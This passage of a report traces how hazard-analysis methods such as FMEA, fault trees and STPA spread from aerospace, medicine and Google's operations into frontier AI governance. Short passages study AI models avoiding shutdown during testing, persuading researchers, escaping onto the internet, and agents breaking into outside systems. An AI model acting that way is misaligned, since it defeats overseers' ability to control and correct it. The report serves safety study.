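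These cases support the weak form of the claim better. The offshore and meat rules each followed a severe accident within a few years, although HACCP had been available for three decades before the meat rule. But the table can't show how much accidents speed up adoption in general, because it doesn't include how quickly use of the methods was already growing before each accident.

The count also depends on how the cases are divided. If each industry counts once and PRA represents spaceflight, accidents explain four industries, other pressures explain four, and nuclear power falls in between. If FMEA represents spaceflight instead, accidents explain three and other pressures explain five. The cases are also not independent. Boeing took fault trees from missiles to airliners, NASA's suppliers took failure analysis into food, and a former astronaut helped bring it to hospitals, so an accident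 or a contract in one industry could influence several cases.

A larger bias comes from including only industries that eventually adopted a method. A proper test would also include industries that had severe accidents but adopted no method, and industries that had neither. American construction is an example of the first kind. About 1,000 of its workers die on the job each year, but no general federal rule requires builders to carry out a formal hazard analysis. Examples of the second kind are much harder to find.

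## 1985 to 2025: software accidents lead to STPA

Most of the methods these industries adopted date from the 1960s and 1970s, when few machines depended on software. Engineers could usually assume that a dangerous machine had something broken in it. Software weakened that assumption, because a program can run exactly as written and still cause an accident. Nancy Leveson had studied such accidents for about two decades when she developed STPA.

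### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, sold the Therac-25 for treating cancer. The machine could aim a beam of electrons at shallow tumours or convert it into X-rays for deeper ones. AECL installed five machines in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

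AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam from running at a dangerous setting. For the Therac-25, the company left some of these out and relied on the computer instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from code for an even older machine. The Therac-20's software contained related errors, but the machine's interlocks had kept them from hurting anyone.

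AECL carried out a formal hazard analysis in March 1983, two years before the first overdose. Its fault tree included the computer, but apparently only as hardware that might break or suffer random electrical errors. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming mistakes, and they left any remaining ones out of the tree. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure.

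Programming mistakes of the kind they had left out then contributed to the overdoses. Parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data, so the machine's behaviour could depend on how fast the operator typed, and a tester who typed slowly would not have seen the problem. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator who chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds could leave the machine set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons.

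AECL remained confident in the machine even after several accidents. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch, modified it, and told users that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. The Tyler clinic reported an overdose the following month, and AECL suggested that the building might have an electrical fault. The clinic found no fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the machine overdosed a second patient four days later.

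AECL analysed the machine again after the accidents and finished in November 1988. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company used FMEA and fault trees and hired a consultant to inspect the code. This time it assumed that software would fail once in 10,000 hours, whatever the type of error, which was crude because some errors are more likely than others. The consultant could not be confident in the code that controlled the beam's energy and scanning, so AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer. Patients would have been much safer if it had kept such interlocks from the start.

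FMEA and fault trees could therefore lead to the right remedy once the analysts accepted that the software might be wrong. The Therac-25 accidents were also unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, the description of what the software should do. In those cases, the code can meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident.

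The overdoses did not quickly make hazard analysis compulsory either. The US Food and Drug Administration first required risk analysis in the design of medical devices in 1996, but only "where appropriate" and without naming a method. It supported the rule with a review of recalls from 1983 to 1989, which traced about 44 per cent of the quality problems to faulty design.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

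NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because of a missing software requirement. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off at touchdown. Leg sensors meant to detect touchdown also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody had told the programmers to ignore it. The software, working as written, probably shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

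Leveson and Thomas describe a less expensive incident on the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks. Because the device had worked, an FMEA of its failures would not have covered this incident.

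Leveson argues more broadly that FMEA and fault trees divide a system into parts or chains of events, study each one, and combine the results. This is reasonable when the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, but less so when software connects them, because a safe action by one part can be dangerous given what another part is doing. Failure probabilities are also harder to justify for software. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick because it sticks more or less at random, but a requirement that leaves out the false signal from a spacecraft's legs will cause the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur.

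In 2004 Leveson published STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an alternative account of how accidents happen. It treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep the system within safe limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether because a part broke or for one of many other reasons.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of whatever it controls, and feedback to keep the model accurate. Leveson took these from earlier work on control theory. A thermostat, for example, has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a simple rule about when the room is too cold, and a thermometer. If the thermometer hangs above a radiator, the thermostat will turn off the boiler while the rest of the room is cold, even though every part works.

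The same description applies to people and organisations. A pilot controls an aircraft, an airline controls how pilots train, and a regulator sets rules for the airline. At Three Mile Island, operators cut the flow of water because an instrument misled them about a valve's position. In STAMP, their mistake belongs to the same category as the Mars Polar Lander's early shutdown, because both followed from misleading feedback.

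Because the model is so broad, almost any accident can fit the description "inadequate control" after the fact, and accidents alone can hardly refute it. The better test is whether engineers who start from the model find hazards that other engineers miss.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA is the hazard-analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate it on an airliner's wheel brakes, which pilots can apply with pedals or leave to a computer that brakes automatically after landing.

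The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, here death, injury and damage to the aircraft. It then lists the hazards, which are dangerous states of the whole aircraft. One is coming too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen if the aircraft slows too little after landing, or if it slows during take-off when it is already too fast to stop on the remaining runway. The team leaves "brake failure" off the list because starting there would focus the analysis on broken parts. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage. The team then reverses each hazard to get a requirement, such as a minimum rate of slowing after touchdown.

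The team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The flight crew is at the top, the brake computer is below it, and the brakes are at the bottom. Arrows pointing down represent commands, such as the crew switching on automatic braking, and arrows pointing up represent feedback, such as wheel speed. The team then works out what information each controller needs to do its job. To brake on landing, the computer needs a signal that weight is resting on the wheels, which indicates that the aircraft has landed. To switch off a faulty computer, the crew needs some indication of the fault. The diagram alone can reveal problems, such as a pilot who is responsible for a decision but gets no information about it.

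**The team lists the unsafe control actions** by asking when each command would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities, which the table applies to the computer's brake command.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The computer does not brake after landing, although the crew has switched on automatic braking |
| Giving it is dangerous | The computer brakes during a normal take-off |
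| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer waits too long after touchdown before braking |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The second row also covers a command of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking harder on one side so that the aircraft swerves. Every entry has to include the circumstances, because braking is dangerous only in some of them. The team analyzes the crew's actions in the same way. Pilots might leave a malfunctioning brake computer on, or switch off a working one while it is preventing a skid.

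The team lists these actions even if the aircraft has a safeguard against them. For example, the pilots can brake by hand if the computer does not, but they might notice too late, and whatever disabled the computer might also affect manual braking.

Finally, the team writes **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. Suppose the computer fails to brake after landing. Its electronics might have failed, as an FMEA would also show. But it might also have calculated that the aircraft had already stopped, because the wheel-speed signal can briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid system is working, or that the aircraft was still in the air. On a wet runway, the tyres can ride on a film of water and turn too slowly to register a landing, and in a crosswind, the weight-on-wheels switches can disagree.

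The team also looks for ways a correct command could have no effect, such as a wiring error or a slow valve. It can then write requirements that address the causes, such as a rule that the computer must never use wheel speed alone to determine that the aircraft has stopped.

Designing against one of these two unsafe actions makes the other more likely, because a computer that detects landings more easily will also more easily detect one that has not happened. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that the switches on its wheels did not register the weight. To keep pilots from using the thrust reversers in flight, the aircraft was designed not to deploy them without that signal. The reversers redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft down. The pilots expected them to work and increased engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards and off the runway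 into an embankment. Five of the eight people aboard died.

A good fault-tree analyst could have found most of this, for example by putting "computer fails to detect the landing" in a tree. But STPA makes the team ask about feedback for every command, so finding such problems depends less on somebody happening to think of them. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe action provably complete, but this is true only of the categories. A team can still leave a controller out of the diagram or fail to consider a wet runway.

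STPA also does not produce a probability, so an aircraft manufacturer still needs a fault tree to show that a design meets a limit such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### Comparisons with FMEA and fault trees

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared their method, STPA, with older techniques, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the others did and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they say, analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Blind tests like these are one of the best ways to compare the methods, but the handbook gives no sample sizes or counts and cites only presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

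Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a more formal test at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. They worked on paper so that software tools would not affect the results. STPA produced significantly more distinct safety requirements for the software. It also took longer, which contradicts the handbook's claim about cost, at least for beginners. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

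The experiment provides useful evidence, but it was small. The students had some background in embedded software but were not safety engineers, and a professional with twenty years' experience of fault trees might have done much better with that method. The researchers counted requirements, and ten trivial requirements can be worth less than one that prevents a crash. Counting requirements also favours STPA because the method converts each unsafe action directly into a requirement, while a fault tree mainly produces combinations of failures. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had developed software to support STPA, so they were not entirely neutral.

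*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found instead that the two methods gave similar results. The study applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, and compared the results with a 2014 STPA analysis of the same system. But its FMEA was broader than the simple form, which covers only how each part might break. It included software that produces the wrong output, faulty communication between components and attacks by hackers. One of its failure modes was unnecessary braking, which STPA would list as an unsafe control action.

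The two studies may disagree because they used different versions of FMEA. A narrow FMEA misses many software problems, but a broad one done by people who understand software may find most of what STPA finds. However, Sulaman and colleagues examined only one system, and if the analysts already knew the STPA results, this could have improved their FMEA.

Leveson has also used the wheel-brake example to compare STPA with ARP 4761, the standard guide to assessing the safety of civil aircraft. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had missed, especially ones involving software, people and operations. Because STPA's inventor ran the comparison, it does not show what an equally committed expert in the older process could have found.

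Differences between teams make all such comparisons hard to interpret. In the earlier hospital experiment, two teams using FMEA found mostly different failures. Suppose one team finds 50 problems with FMEA and another finds 50 with STPA, and the lists have 15 in common. The 35 problems that only the STPA team found may not show an advantage of STPA, because a second FMEA team might have added just as many. A fair trial would need several teams for each method, and judges who did not know which method each problem came from.

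The evidence therefore supports using STPA on software-heavy systems, especially alongside older methods, but not the claim that STPA always finds everything those methods find, at lower cost.

### Missile defence, cars and aircraft

The first large use of STPA, like the origin of fault trees in the Minuteman program more than 40 years earlier, came from a military customer facing a new danger. Around 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency was preparing to deploy a new ballistic missile defense system and wanted an independent assessment of the risk of launching an interceptor by mistake. The agency had not had such an accident. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes how analysts using STPA found many ways one could happen, including some in which every component worked as intended. This was only one assessment, however, and the Department of Defense's general safety standard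 of 2012 did not require STPA.

Car makers had a different reason to be interested in STPA. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics, but a driver-assistance system can be dangerous without a fault, for example when its camera cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases and presents STPA as one method engineers can use. ISO issued a preliminary version in January 2019 and the full standard in 2022. That year, SAE International also published a recommended practice for using STPA on cars.

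In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash fits the type of problem that ISO 21448 addresses, and it drew attention to the subject, but work on the standard had already begun. The spread of driver-assistance systems better explains why the standard was developed. ISO 21448 does not require STPA, so a car maker can follow it using other methods.

Civil aviation is a harder case for the weak form of the claim. The two 737 MAX crashes closely match Leveson's account of accidents, because MCAS kept giving a dangerous command in response to false feedback. STPA had existed for more than a decade by then, yet the FAA's 2024 safety rule did not require it. The crashes led regulators to demand better use of the methods they already recognised. Accidents seem to help a method spread most when regulators already know it.

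### Google

Google has published one of the fullest accounts of a company adopting STPA voluntarily. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Maps running, had traditionally used "error budgets", which let a team release changes quickly until it had used up an agreed amount of failure. The team then had to slow down. Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that error budgets work badly for leaks of private data or permanent loss of users' files, because no amount of either is acceptable. Google's systems had also become too complicated for engineers to analyse by tracing how data moved through them.

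The main example is a 2021 outage at Google. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service can use, and a program automatically lowers the limit for services that use less than their share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so people could catch such mistakes, but no one received a warning about the cut. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

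In STPA's terms, the program gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances because its feedback was wrong. The engineers had paid more attention to how it calculated new limits than to where its information came from. The system had been in a hazardous state for weeks before the outage, so a warning to a human would probably have prevented it.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA has since found "hundreds of scenarios" in some of Google's most complex systems, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. They say Google fixed problems before the problems caused outages, but they don't say how many of the scenarios were serious or how many an ordinary design review would have found.

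Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* gives a more specific example. Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, asked developers for an hour and a half of their time to examine a planned program for closing roads on the map. They found about three gaps in the design. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add only the changes. If it failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no change, so it would never try again, and drivers could end up on a road closed for a parade. The program needed to check the map itself instead of the old list. Reviewers had already approved the design, so this is better evidence than the outage, where Google's engineers knew the answer in advance.

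Google also changed the method. Snover, a senior engineer, describes MIT's approach as one for nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to deal with every scenario. Google's engineers instead prioritize cheap fixes that remove many problems. This is practical for an online map, but a rare problem that is expensive to fix could remain a low priority even if it would do the most damage.

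Google's engineers have become advocates for STPA. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025), a conference talk, claims that the method had prevented major incidents. Slides for a workshop at SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, describe an incident that "never happened" because of it. Since a prevented outage can't be observed, these claims depend on Google's judgement of what would have happened if a flaw had not been fixed. By March 2026, Google staff were teaching alongside a co-author of the handbook (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*).

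It is unclear whether an accident prompted Google to start using STPA. Google began STPA training in 2021, the year of the outage, but does not say which came first or whether one led to the other. A very similar failure, also involving a mistaken cut in a service's capacity, had taken down Gmail and YouTube for about 45 minutes in December 2020. Such outages probably made engineers more receptive to STPA. Outages count as accidents in this report, so Google is not a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. But no regulator or customer required Google to use STPA, and its stated reasons are growing complexity and losses it could not tolerate even once.

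Getting engineers to use the method was harder than interesting them in it. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* (Holthaus) begins its account of the training with a class of 40 people. Engineers enjoyed the stories about spacecraft but did not see how they applied to software with no physical parts, so the instructors switched to examples from Google. The instructors also had difficulty teaching people in two days to draw a control structure at the right level of detail. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, registration filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google responded with short tutorials and recorded lessons that engineers could work through while analysing their own systems, though it still expected an STPA expert to join them later.

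## 2018 to June 2026: proposals and first uses in AI before the major agent incidents

Google's engineers used STPA on programs that people had written line by line. An AI model gets most of its behaviour from training, so engineers have no design document to check for missing requirements. Customers can also use one model for thousands of purposes that its developer never considered. Researchers adapted several of the older methods to AI anyway, and at least one frontier developer, OpenAI, published a hazard analysis of a product. By June 2026 lawmakers had begun to require risk assessments of the largest models. It was much harder to find evidence that a hazard analysis had changed what a developer built.

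### Self-driving cars

The companies building self-driving cars took their methods from older industries. Waymo, which began as a Google project, listed fault trees and FMEA among its methods in a safety report of October 2017. General Motors listed both, along with HAZOP, in its own report in January 2018. Both reports came out before a self-driving test car had killed anyone. But their example, like that of the rest of the car industry, cannot refute the strong form of the claim, because fatal car crashes were already common and a driver had died in May 2016 while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

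In the Tempe crash of March 2018, the Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent needless stops, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of safety redundancy. The human operator was looking at a phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

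The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as a contributing factor. Several of the other problems were design decisions, so an FMEA confined to broken parts could have missed them. In STPA, analysts consider what happens if each command comes too late, which would have led them straight to the one-second delay.

Uber suspended its tests and resumed them on a smaller scale that December, with two people in each car. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists a recommendation that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks across a company. The NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal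 car-safety regulator, to require every developer to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept these assessments voluntary. Its main new requirement, in June 2021, was that companies report crashes, which gives the regulator information only after something has gone wrong.

A new standard did follow within about two years. The *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600 after the standards body UL, requires a safety case, gives engineers long lists of things to consider when they write one, and covers risk analysis. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and does not cover road tests of prototypes. The Uber car was a prototype on a road test, so UL 4600 would not have applied to the test that killed the pedestrian, though the crash probably made companies more willing to use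 the standard.

The clearest legal requirement came from United Nations vehicle rules that apply in Europe, Japan and elsewhere. A regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in June 2020, requires manufacturers to show the approval authority a hazard analysis and suggests FMEA, fault trees and STPA as possible bases for it. An older UN rule on steering had similar wording about FMEA and fault trees. The regulators were therefore extending an existing practice to a new technology, much as the Air Registration Board did with automatic landing.

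### Early proposals for other kinds of AI

Outside the car industry, researchers had no existing rules to build on. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) lists several early attempts to apply hazard analysis to AI. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues adapted HAZOP for computer vision. In 2017, Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for a superintelligent AI escaping human control and taking over, which has never happened. Fear of a new technology was enough to prompt these analyses, as it had been for Minuteman, but the researchers had no contracts requiring developers to use them.

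The first detailed proposal for bringing FMEA into an AI company came mostly from staff at Google. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit that runs while a product is in development. The auditors write down what the system is for and whom it could affect, and map the people and components involved. They then start the FMEA, use it to choose what to test, and revise it based on the results. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of large-scale AI products.

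One of their examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The booth might work well on average but fail for some autistic people, or for people from places where people don't smile in formal photographs. An FMEA would list that failure before launch, so the auditors would know to test for it. The company could then change the design so that the automatic trigger stays off unless a customer chooses it, instead of only adding a warning.

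Their second example is software that screens reports of child abuse, where a missed case could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could separate a family. In this case, the auditors might recommend cancelling the project. Both clients are fictional, so the examples illustrate how the audit should work but aren't evidence that it does. Raji and colleagues also expected resistance, because AI companies prided themselves on speed and a proper audit was, in their words, "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

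### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

Codex was an OpenAI model that turned written instructions into code. Programmers used it through GitHub's Copilot assistant from 2021. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI analysed the dangers of offering Codex to customers. They say they did the analysis because the technology was new, and they do not cite an accident as a reason.

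The team began by evaluating what Codex could do, because nobody was sure. Hazard analysts usually know this about the machine they are studying. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It also failed at programs that run several processes at once. The team used these results to judge how likely each hazard was.

It then searched for hazards in six areas:

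- the uses people might make of the model, including in health care and safety-critical machines;
- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its user intends;
- the design of the product, including its documentation and the data behind it;
- law and regulation;
- defence and security;
- economic and environmental effects.

For each hazard, the team recorded what could trigger it and what would follow. It rated severity in four categories and probability in five, adapting both scales from the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E. The two ratings together determined who could accept the risk.

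| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Critical | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Major | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
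| Minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Finally, the team proposed controls, rated the hazard again as if they were in place, and stated how someone could check that they worked.

When a programmer asks Codex to extend code that contains a subtle bug, Codex tends to continue in the same style and add more bugs, which could expose the data of everyone who uses the finished program. The team rated this hazard critical and probable, which means stopping to fix it. It proposed controls including security-scanning tools, further training and better documentation. With these controls, the team rated the hazard critical and occasional, so senior managers would still have to decide whether to accept it.

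Another entry, on the risk that someone uses Codex to help build a weapon or an aircraft system that kills people, is less convincing. The team rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not write anything so complicated. The main controls were limits on how much a customer could use the model, and with them the severity rating fell from catastrophic to major. But limits on use would make such a weapon harder to build without making the deaths it caused any less severe. The new rating also makes no practical difference, because both combinations of severity and probability are acceptable after a management review.

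The "improbable" rating matters more because it depended on the weakness of one model in about 2021, and later coding agents could do far more. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS had rested on a similarly fragile assumption. Khlaaf and colleagues recognised the danger and recommended evaluating Codex's capabilities continuously while it was in use.

Their severity scale also needed more work. It puts "direct harm" in the same catastrophic category as death, but defines direct harm broadly enough to include abusive text that makes someone suffer.

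OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable analysis of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, or of its later coding agents, though it may have continued such work privately. Its reports on new models have mostly covered evaluations, red-teaming and safeguards. Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, had left the company by the time the earlier analysis came out, and a method that depends on one or two experts can easily fall out of use when they leave.

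The analysis's effect on the product is also uncertain. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended measures such as highlighting machine-written code and adding short delays so that programmers would read it before accepting it. They did not report which of these OpenAI adopted, and they called the effect of each control on risk an open question. The Codex case therefore shows that a frontier developer could use a formal method voluntarily and without an accident, but not that the analysis changed the design or that the practice lasted.

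### What people inside the companies thought

In the summer of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six technology companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The participants' jobs included assessing the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer and participant then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

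Most interviewees liked both STPA and FMEA. They were already trying to imagine harms before launch, often by brainstorming, and both methods gave them steps to follow. They thought STPA was better at showing how a model affects the people and systems around it, while FMEA looked more familiar and easier to start. The interviews are weak evidence of how well either method works, because nobody tried one on a real product. Only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers, and people who assess risks for a living have more reason than most to welcome better tools for it.

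The interviewees were much better placed to describe the obstacles. Product teams earned credit for launching features, so a risk assessment that delayed a launch counted against them. At some companies the ethical review was optional. A team that found a problem might have no authority to make anyone fix it. One product manager said that the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new kind of employee. Rismani and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and found similar problems with incentives and pace.

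Other obstacles were technical. An FMEA starts with a list of parts or functions, but a large model does not have a separate part for each thing it does. A control diagram needs a boundary, and one researcher said it was hard to get anyone to write down a model of the entire system. An analyst of an aircraft brake knows that it will be used on an aircraft, but a language model may have no particular use, and interviewees asked how either method could work on such a model.

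Many of them reasonably wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. But companies could produce that evidence only by trying the method, so each had a reason to wait for another to go first. A regulator can break this kind of deadlock with a rule, or a customer can with a contract, as the Air Force did with its seven Minuteman contractors.

### Risk techniques and safety cases for frontier developers

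By 2023 researchers were addressing their advice directly to frontier developers. Koessler and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, started from an international standard on risk assessment and looked at practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques and chose ten.

Koessler and Schuett left FMEA off their list, along with most other methods that engineers had first developed for hardware, because they considered a broken component an unlikely cause of an AI catastrophe. They thought fault trees and event trees were too simple to use alone, because these reduce a complex mix of technical, commercial and political causes to a chain of yes-or-no events. They included STPA but gave it the lowest of their three grades, "encouraged". They gave the top grade to lists that classify risks, a procedure for combining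 experts' forecasts, and tables that rank risks by likelihood and severity.

This ranking favours techniques that a company can start using quickly. But sorting and scoring risks is most useful after somebody has found them. The Codex table shows how much a score can depend on an assumption about what a model cannot do. Koessler and Schuett knew their ten techniques would not be sufficient, so they advised companies to use several at once and also to keep testing models.

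One of their suggestions was to analyse the evaluations themselves as possible sources of harm, by asking how a model might avoid being shut down while researchers were testing it. A team might find that nobody watches the model when one researcher hands over to another, or that the model could persuade a researcher to let it continue. They also listed a model "escaping" onto the internet among the emergencies a company should plan for. Developers therefore had the idea and a simple method for applying it three years before their agents broke into outside systems in July 2026.

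In a 2023 survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98 per cent of 51 experts from developers, universities and civil society agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model. The question did not specify a method, which made it easier to agree with.

In 2024 several groups proposed that developers write safety cases. In March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make. The first three are that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, and that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The fourth relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy. In November, researchers including staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute published a template for the first kind, applied to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, finds a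 proxy test for each, and, if the model does poorly on the tests, argues that it is not yet dangerous.

This safety case, like any other, covers only the hazards it lists. The 2024 proposals gave developers a way to present evidence of safety, but a developer could follow them and still identify hazards by brainstorming rather than with a formal method.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. The developers acted because they feared what their future models might do and because governments were pressing them to explain how they would respond, not because of a severe AI accident.

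Companies quickly adopted this new kind of safety policy. But these policies typically begin with a short list of dangerous capabilities that experts have already chosen, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. That helps explain why, in 2025, Mylius found no structured method of identifying hazards in any of them.

A year later, this had changed only slightly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks and working out how each could arise. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from losing control of a model. It is still developing an approach to harmful manipulation. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which is similar to a safety case. But OpenAI's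 account of how it identifies and analyses risks does not name FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP or STPA, or lay out steps that an outsider could check.

OpenAI's framework places a model in the top tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Like any capability evaluation, this leaves out the model's surroundings, which a hazard analysis would include. OpenAI does consider safeguards separately, but the tier itself doesn't reflect how the model is deployed or tested. A weaker model whose test network has a route to the internet could be more dangerous than a stronger one without such a route.

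OpenAI applies this framework's processes to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

### Laws passed before a major accident

Governments also acted before a severe accident, though with some difficulty. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Newsom objected to the bill's design but agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

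SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also follow it, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law requires them to explain their approach to recognised standards and to the risks of using models internally. It does not require any named method of hazard analysis, so a developer can comply by describing a process based on expert discussion and capability evaluations.

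The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Developers that sign agree to identify risks through a structured process, write scenarios showing how each could cause harm, and model the risks with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code does not name a method either. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duty to assess systemic risks applies whether or not a company signs.

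The Code does not name a hazard-analysis method, but that matters less than what regulators will accept. Europe's Seveso Directive named none either, and the American chemical rule named several but allowed a checklist. If European regulators accept an expert workshop as state-of-the-art risk modelling, the Code will change little. If they expect a method whose steps they can follow, the Code could bring hazard analysis into frontier AI much as certification brought it into aviation.

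OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework to meet both California's law and the European Code, so these rules had already changed what at least one developer documented. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, before July 2026. These laws count against the broad claim that nobody regulates a technology's dangers until a disaster. They are weaker evidence against the strong form defined here, which concerns formal hazard-analysis methods, because a developer could comply with California's law without using one; the European Code comes closest to a counterexample.

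### Weaker promises to stop

Some voluntary commitments weakened as legal requirements grew. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, earlier versions of which had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

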